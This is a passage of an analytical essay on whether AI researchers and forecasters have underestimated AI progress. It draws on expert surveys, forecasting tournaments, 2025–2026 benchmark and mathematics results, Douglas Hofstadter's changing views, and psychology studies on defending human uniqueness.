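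The argument holds only if AGI researchers were optimists before they joined the field and learned nothing there that justified an earlier date. AI Impacts admits that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the gap was smaller. They defined HLMI by a lower standard, machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date was 2040 among people from two AGI conferences, 2050 among the most-cited AI authors, and 2048 among participants in a philosophy of AI conference, who were often critical of large claims for AI.

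### Who refuses to answer

The philosophers' median might have been later if the firmest sceptics had taken part. Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1970s that computers could not do what people do, was a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told Müller and Bostrom. He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing the questions was a waste of time.

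Only 31 per cent of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted replied, from 10 per cent in a Greek AI association to 65 per cent at the AGI conferences. To learn what the others thought, they picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two most-cited authors gave dates around 2025, about 25 years before their group's median. The philosophy participant's date was later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for them to be confident. The 25 who still did not reply may also have been more like Dreyfus than the three who did.

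A low response rate only produces bias if the people who stay away think differently:

non-response bias = share who did not answer × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15 per cent. If its respondents gave an average 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and those who didn't respond would have said 40 per cent, the survey would overstate the field's average by 8.5 percentage points. There would be no bias if the non-respondents would also have said 50 per cent.

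Grace and colleagues tried to keep that difference small by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, and only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts and alarmists did not dominate the survey. But these checks can't show whether sceptics were less likely to reply than other researchers of the same age and country. The mix of countries also affects the forecasts, because in all three surveys respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

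### Asking without numbers

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and left no room for concerns its designers hadn't thought of. They also point out that the organisation that ran it focuses on existential risk.

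Their own survey at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024, so its answers also reflect past views. They invited almost 100,000 authors of AI papers, had a response rate of 7.6 per cent and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 per cent misuse, 8.8 per cent misinformation and only 3.4 per cent existential risk.

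That low figure is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. False information also ranked first when AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, with 86 per cent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to the same survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

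The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she and her colleagues sorted them by hand, using categories that involved subjective judgement. They put worries about alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) under headings separate from existential risk. Adding all of these to existential risk would give 12 per cent, or less if some answers fell under several headings.

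The critics are right that an open question can bring up things nobody thought to list. For example, 5.1 per cent of the UCL respondents worried most about hype, which is relevant to the fear of overclaiming. The critics are less convincing when they say that probability surveys hide disagreement, since Grace and colleagues published the wide spread of individual answers. And an open question about worries can't show whether experts' timelines are too late, because it produces no dates to compare with events.

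### A checklist for a usable question

Before calling the difference between two groups' forecasts a bias, a reader can check the following:

1. Would two strangers agree on whether the event had happened? The UCL team asked whether AGI is "inevitable" without a definition or a date, so the 51 per cent who agreed may have had very different things in mind.
2. Is it clear whether the question concerns what machines can do or what employers use them for?
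3. Did both groups get the same words, after the same earlier questions?
4. Did the researchers ask for the number that they report?
5. Did they try more than one format? *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey that first explained what 0, 50 and 100 per cent mean, then gave respondents either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. For small risks, it helps to give both a percentage and a number of cases, such as "5 per cent, or five in every 100".
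6. Could respondents say "never", or "less than any of these"? Müller and Bostrom offered "never" but left those answers out of their averages, although 16.5 per cent of respondents chose it for the date by which HLMI would be 90 per cent likely.
7. How did the researchers choose people, how many replied, and what is known about the rest? A clear rule for membership helps. Most of LEAP's superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.
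8. Did both groups answer at about the same time?
9. Are both results medians, or both means? Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 and a mean of 2081, because nobody could choose a year before 2012 but anyone could choose one as late as 5000.

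## Checking past forecasts against what happened

The three suspected motives would all make AI experts underestimate AI, so they are needed as an explanation only if experts have in fact underestimated it. Many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated AI progress, while forecasters in 2022 underestimated it.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. The wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24.

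Muehlhauser (2016), who collected these forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973 and finds that later writers exaggerate that optimism. They often quote Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but leave out that he still expected people to hold jobs in rough manual work and face-to-face services, where they would keep the greatest advantage. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains at least one factual error, since it gets Alan Turing's first name wrong.

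A 1972 survey is a fairer sample of past forecasts than famous quotations are. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. No such machine existed in 2022, so about three-fifths of the forecasts were too early. The rest may still turn out to be right or too late.

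If the date forecast for human-level AI passes without it, we know the forecast was too early, but nobody can show that a forecast was too late until human-level AI arrives. Before that, a list of failed forecasts will contain only those that were too early, even if most of the field leaned towards late dates. To see errors in both directions, we need forecasts of milestones that machines have already reached.

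### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

One theory also explains the early dates by a motive. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007, experts predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered the predictions from literature going back to 1950.

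Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, either the midpoint of a range or the year by which the forecaster gave AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that year with the predicted arrival of AI. If the law were true, the two years would usually be close together, but they were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 cases, or 22 per cent. About nine would have been that close by chance if the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each forecaster's expected death. The hope of rescue therefore explains few of the predictions, if any.

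Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. That distance would suit researchers because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for the forecast to be proved wrong during their careers. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, which Armstrong and Sotala consider weak evidence for this theory. But 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39 per cent) fell in the same range, and these journalists, writers and amateurs mostly had no research career to protect. People may simply say twenty years when they have little information. They tend to develop good judgement at tasks that give them quick feedback, which forecasting human-level AI does not.

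The database has weaknesses. It contains only what people chose to publish, and Muehlhauser later found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one such collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong also had to interpret vague statements. A 1980 forecast of "within forty years" could mean a range with its midpoint in 2000 or a deadline of 2020, and only the first reading puts it in the 16-to-25-year group.

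### What forecasters expected in 2022

Better evidence comes from forecasts with clear questions and short deadlines. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The outcomes of 38 questions were known by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

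Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual outcomes.

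| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake with climate technology and expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

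The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology generally expect more of it, and the AI experts were lucky that theirs was the one that sped up.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success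 therefore doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI scores, but it does mean that forecasters should have a good reason to depart from a trend in either direction.

### How surprising was the Olympiad result?

The logarithmic score measures how badly a forecast missed, using the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

surprise in bits = −log₂(*p*)

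One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads, two bits the surprise of seeing two heads in a row, and so on. For the Olympiad gold medal, the figures are:

experts: −log₂(0.086) ≈ 3.5 bits

superforecasters: −log₂(0.023) ≈ 5.4 bits

The result should have surprised the experts about as much as flipping three or four heads in a row, and the superforecasters about as much as flipping five or six.

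If AI had not reached gold, the superforecasters' lower forecast would have beaten the experts' by a tenth of a bit, with a surprise of 0.03 bits against 0.13. AI did reach gold, and the superforecasters lost by 1.9 bits. Their forecast had the better expected score only if the true chance of gold was below about 5 per cent. Forecasters minimise their expected surprise by reporting the probability they believe, so they can't improve their expected score by reporting a higher or lower one.

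A single miss is weak evidence of bias, since an event with a 2.3 per cent chance happens about once in 43 times. All four AI outcomes in the table were higher than forecasters expected, but the misses are not independent. Each outcome depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have got all four wrong.

### Superforecasters missed by more

Superforecasters usually have no career in AI, so a licensing law would not threaten their income, and they have no record of broken promises about robots to make them cautious. Yet they underestimated AI by more than the experts did. People can evidently underestimate AI without wanting to avoid regulation or fearing overclaiming, so a low forecast from an AI expert is not enough to show either motive. The comparison is weaker evidence about attachment to the human mind, since superforecasters could share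 that attachment.

One objection is that superforecasters may have relied on the experts and copied their bias. They can't have copied the experts' tournament forecasts very closely. If they averaged the experts' 8.6 per cent with their own estimate, they gave the experts at most 27 per cent of the weight, and that much only if their own estimate was zero. But they may also have read articles and interviews in which AI experts sounded more cautious than they were in the tournament, which could have lowered the superforecasters' numbers.

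Another possibility is that superforecasters knew less about AI. Suppose that someone with an expert's knowledge and no motive to mislead would have given the gold medal a 20 per cent chance. Superforecasters who didn't know how quickly language models were improving might say 2.3 per cent, while experts who knew but wanted to avoid regulation might say 8.6 per cent. The experts would then be more accurate, even though only they had a motive to mislead. To measure the effect of a motive, we would need forecasters who know as much as AI experts but have nothing at stake, and such people are hard to find.

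### The forecasts for 2025

A more recent group of forecasters predicted AI benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the 421 responses.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
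| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
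| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They also underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

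These people were not typical AI experts. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. They also had an easier task than the XPT's forecasters, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of almost three, and some answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. So their success doesn't prove that enthusiasts are generally better calibrated than established researchers.

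Forecasts for Cybench may have been too low partly because respondents expected companies to avoid regulation. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found that many expected companies to hold back high cybersecurity scores because publishing them would bring more scrutiny. These respondents lowered their forecasts to allow for this, but companies were less reluctant to publish high scores than they expected.

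AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters' median date for HLMI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The project is known for short timelines, and three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner. Accurate benchmark forecasts for one year don't show whose timeline is right, because people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean.

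### LEAP's forecasts since late 2025

LEAP's panel is closer to the people whom governments consult. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists and staff of AI companies, but also economists and policy specialists, so not all of them are AI experts in the sense used here. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score expected for 2030 within weeks of the survey closing. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

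Much the same happened the following spring. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's next relevant survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

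Panellists in that survey also forecast when AGI would arrive. It was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80 per cent. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

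The condition makes a difference to what the experts' 2050 means. If there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. The experts put the conditional chance at 75 per cent by 2065, so it reaches 62.5 per cent around 2057. This date is approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

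Superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their date for AGI is slightly earlier, and they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Superforecasters would be unlikely to predict faster progress than the experts if they were only following expert opinion.

### Two famous problems solved in 2026

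In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter said at least 50 per cent and the most pessimistic quarter said 10 per cent or less.

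AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal AI system that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. It includes a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Lean proof ran to 17 million lines, and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had verified it. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could sensibly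 predict when it would be solved, because solving it would take insight instead of steady work.

The panel seems to have badly underestimated AI, but its forecasts also reflect the question's strict rule for counting a problem as solved. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Institute recognises it, which takes at least two years from publication. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. So neither of the 2026 proofs can count for 2027, though they might count for 2030. An expert who saw a 50 per cent chance of a proof in time, and a 40 per cent chance that the Clay Institute would then recognise it by 2030, should have answered 20 per cent, which would make them look much less optimistic about AI than they were.

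Many panellists probably overlooked the rule. To count for 2027, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey, so the median forecast of 10 per cent makes little sense if they applied it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP and knew about the rule, gave 2 per cent for 2027, 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. If the median expert meant that AI had a 10 per cent chance of producing a solution by 2027, the proofs were a surprise of 3.3 bits, about the same as the Olympiad gold medal was for the XPT's experts.

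The panellists' reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Some who gave low forecasts sensibly relied on the two-year rule. Others argued that the problems required "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or a kind of creativity that current AI lacked, and they soon turned out to be wrong. Many who gave high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Another company's AI did so after about twenty months.

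That statement was closer to the truth than most of the panel's forecasts, though a sceptic could easily have dismissed it as commercial hype. Other company leaders have been less accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes Elon Musk's remark in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. At that point, the best system still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks.

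The Navier–Stokes proof also seems to have surprised people at OpenAI, whose model produced it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The remark deserves limited weight, because a surprising result is better publicity for a company with a product to sell. But if it was sincere, even people with inside information and a financial interest in AI's success underestimated what their own system could do a week later.

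### How forecasters have changed their minds

LEAP can also show how the same people revise their views. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

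| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Upward revisions can be a sign that earlier forecasts were too low. Forecasters who expect new evidence to raise their estimates should raise them straight away, so over many surveys unbiased forecasters should move up about as much as they move down. A single pair of surveys can't establish a pattern. Most of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times barely changed their forecasts, while 15 per cent raised theirs and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one level.

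The superforecasters moved their forecasts almost twice as far as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. We would expect this if the superforecasters had started out knowing less about AI and were catching up, although they could also have been moving towards expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute finished collecting these answers on 11 May 2026, four months before the Navier–Stokes proof.

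## Testing for attachment to the human mind

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated the probability of what AI went on to do, but we can't tell from their scores why. Alan Turing suggested one possible reason in 1950. Among the objections he expected to the idea of thinking machines was that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He thought people seldom said this openly but that it affected most people who considered the question, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more highly than others do. He didn't try to refute the objection, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

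Turing offered no evidence for this, and it may not apply to AI experts. They are intellectual people, but many chose careers building thinking machines and would be proud to succeed, which could make them overrate what they build. Turing also gave an explanation for doubt about thinking machines that doesn't require any motive. A person has seen thousands of machines, nearly all made for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and naturally concludes that machines have to be like that, which can be badly wrong.

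### Moving the standard after a machine meets it

People often call a task a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it, and then stop. Turing similarly wrote that if you explain how a machine might do what a critic says it can't, the critic will probably think the method "really rather base". *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin, who heard people dismiss each new advance as mimicry and pattern matching rather than real intelligence. Monin points out that people learn by imitation too.

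Changing one's mind about a task can also be the right response to evidence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess, so Hofstadter concluded that chess is more mechanical than people had realised.

One way to tell whether a new standard reflects learning or bias is to ask what it can be used to predict. "That's only pattern matching" is a useful claim if it means that a system will fail on problems unlike those it has seen. Suppose a sceptic says this about a program that solves geometry problems. A colleague then invents twenty problems of a new kind, and the program solves eighteen. If she meant her claim as a prediction, the sceptic will now think better of the program. If she still says "only pattern matching"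 and can't describe any result that would change her mind, no machine could meet her standard.

We can also ask whether she would apply the same standard to a person. The mathematician Steven Strogatz wondered about this in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (July 2026). An AI model had recently solved a long-standing problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried. Strogatz said mathematicians would consider this an "aesthetic high point" if a person had done it, but he wondered whether it was "sort of easy" for a system that can draw on all the published work and try many combinations. His guest Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is often sceptical about AI, said she considered it creative, but didn't know how many wrong paths the system had followed first. That number would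 help to show whether the solution was easy for the system.

### Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter has described feeling the threat that Turing had in mind. He is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about how a mind can arise from matter, and has long studied how people and programs make analogies. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023, Kim asked him what frightened him about AI. He said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now part of him thought AI would eclipse humanity in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He called it traumatic to have his core beliefs collapse, and said AI made him feel "diminished".

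Hofstadter had a motive for expecting human-level AI to be far away. A program called EMI had composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin, and when a pianist played it alongside a real Chopin mazurka at a leading music school, many of the staff mistook EMI's for the real one. Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that this had terrified him. He said afterwards that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

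But his own account of his late forecast is much like Turing's innocent explanation. He learned about computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he concluded that they were rigid. He had always believed that a machine could think in principle, which someone protecting the human mind might be expected to deny. He also changed his mind, even though the new conclusion depressed him. This fits Kunda's view that people accept unwelcome conclusions when they can't build a respectable case against them. His wish may still have delayed the change, but nobody can say by how much.

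Hofstadter's changes to the title of one essay give an idea of how far he moved. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that in about 1993 he wrote "Who will be we, in 2493?", which asked whether our machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to change it to 2033. The date had gone from 500 years away to about 100, and then to eight. He didn't attach probabilities to these years, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

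People who knew only Hofstadter's published work learned late that he had changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a commentary on the interview, says that critics of AI had widely cited his attacks on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, while he had been expressing his fears in private since at least 2014. In July 2023, soon after the interview appeared, he wrote in The Atlantic that it was an illusion to think machines could validly replace human authors, as The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reported. He could believe that GPT-4 wrote badly and dread its successors without contradiction, but someone who read only the essay would have had little idea how soon he thought they might come.

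### Experiments on the public

Psychologists have tested, mostly on lay people, whether thoughts of AI make people defend human uniqueness. Monin and Erik Santoro ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten that they considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all twenty, and the gap was much larger for the distinctive ones.

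In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half of them about advances in AI and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human, and those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In another study, people gave those attributes more weight after simply being told that AI was improving.

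Santoro and Monin had also expected the people who read about AI to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but they didn't. This counts against the idea that people stop valuing logic once computers are good at it. The ratings also measure what people think matters about being human, not what they think AI can do, so someone who decides that love matters more than logic may still forecast HLMI accurately. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin add that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

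A label experiment comes closer to measuring a capability judgement, because people rate identical work that is said to come from a human or from an AI. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 people in total. Participants liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when they were told that AI had made it. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

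Attachment to the human mind would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that only people can be creative. Someone who holds that belief will conclude from the label that the picture isn't creative, even if the belief gives them no comfort. Others may value a work partly for the effort behind it. *Know Your Author* (2026), which applies the same design to short stories, suggests that an AI label may make readers assume a text was "generated in seconds" and enjoy it less. People also think less of a painting when they learn it is a forgery, without denying the forger's skill.

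A label can reverse a reader's preference. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people choosing between literary texts by humans and by AI picked the AI text 47.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 per cent of the time when the labels were swapped. If the two labels had equal and opposite effects, readers who saw no labels would have chosen the AI text about 55 per cent of the time, so the correct labels turned a small majority into a minority. The researchers found a similar bias when they described the author as "an award-winning AI".

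AI models acting as judges reacted even more strongly, choosing the AI text only 29.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct. They may have learned this prejudice from human writing, but they presumably have no pride in the human mind to protect, so their choices suggest that a judge can mark down text labelled as AI without feeling threatened.

Neither Santoro and Monin nor Millet's team tested AI experts. Experts may feel less threatened by AI than other people do, because they know more about how it works and have had longer to get used to it. But if Turing was right about intellectual people, they may feel more threatened.

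### Errors in judging language models

Experts can also underrate AI because of how they test it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. For example, a student might know the answers but fail an exam because of nerves, or pass it by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are good at spotting language models that do well on a test without being competent, but often overlook competent models that do badly.

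"Auxiliary oversight" is the error of assuming that a model which fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study, people handled sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples of the task. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

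Another error is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system isn't truly competent if it succeeds by a different method from ours. Suppose a model adds numbers by a method that no person uses, but gets the right answer even for sums it has never seen. It can add, by Millière and Rathkopf's standard. A model that had only memorised an enormous table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. Hofstadter's prediction about chess involved a similar assumption. Experiments had shown that the best human players rely on recognising patterns, and he came to believe that programs would need to do so too, but Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of moves.

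A critic might reply that human thought is the right standard, because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and because models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start by comparing models with ourselves, but they don't agree that a model must resemble us to be competent. If we define reasoning as something only a brain can do, our conclusion that machines can't reason comes from the definition and not from any experiment.

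Neither error requires pride. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that machine learning researchers who underrate models are mostly trying, reasonably, to avoid the opposite error, anthropomorphism, which means seeing human traits in a system without enough evidence.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, looked for anthropomorphic language in the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" wherever an abstract mentioned a system, and counted the abstract as anthropomorphic if a human pronoun fit better in at least one sentence. The share of such abstracts rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. Much of this may be shorthand,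 since a researcher who calls a model "confused" may only mean that it gives inconsistent answers. Still, computer scientists don't seem especially reluctant to describe machines in human terms.

### Doubts that rest on argument

The best defence of the sceptics is that they treat claims about AI as scientists should treat any surprising claim. In her conversation with Strogatz, Mitchell illustrated this with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading people's faces. Mitchell also described an AI system that seemed good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording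 of the questions gave away the answers.

A sceptic who runs such tests risks undermining their own view, because the system might pass. Mitchell also wants researchers to distinguish performance from competence, as Millière and Rathkopf do. She openly admits to having been wrong, and told Quanta Magazine that she never would have dreamed that training models on huge amounts of human language and images could bring AI this far. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that she is protecting a belief regardless of the evidence.

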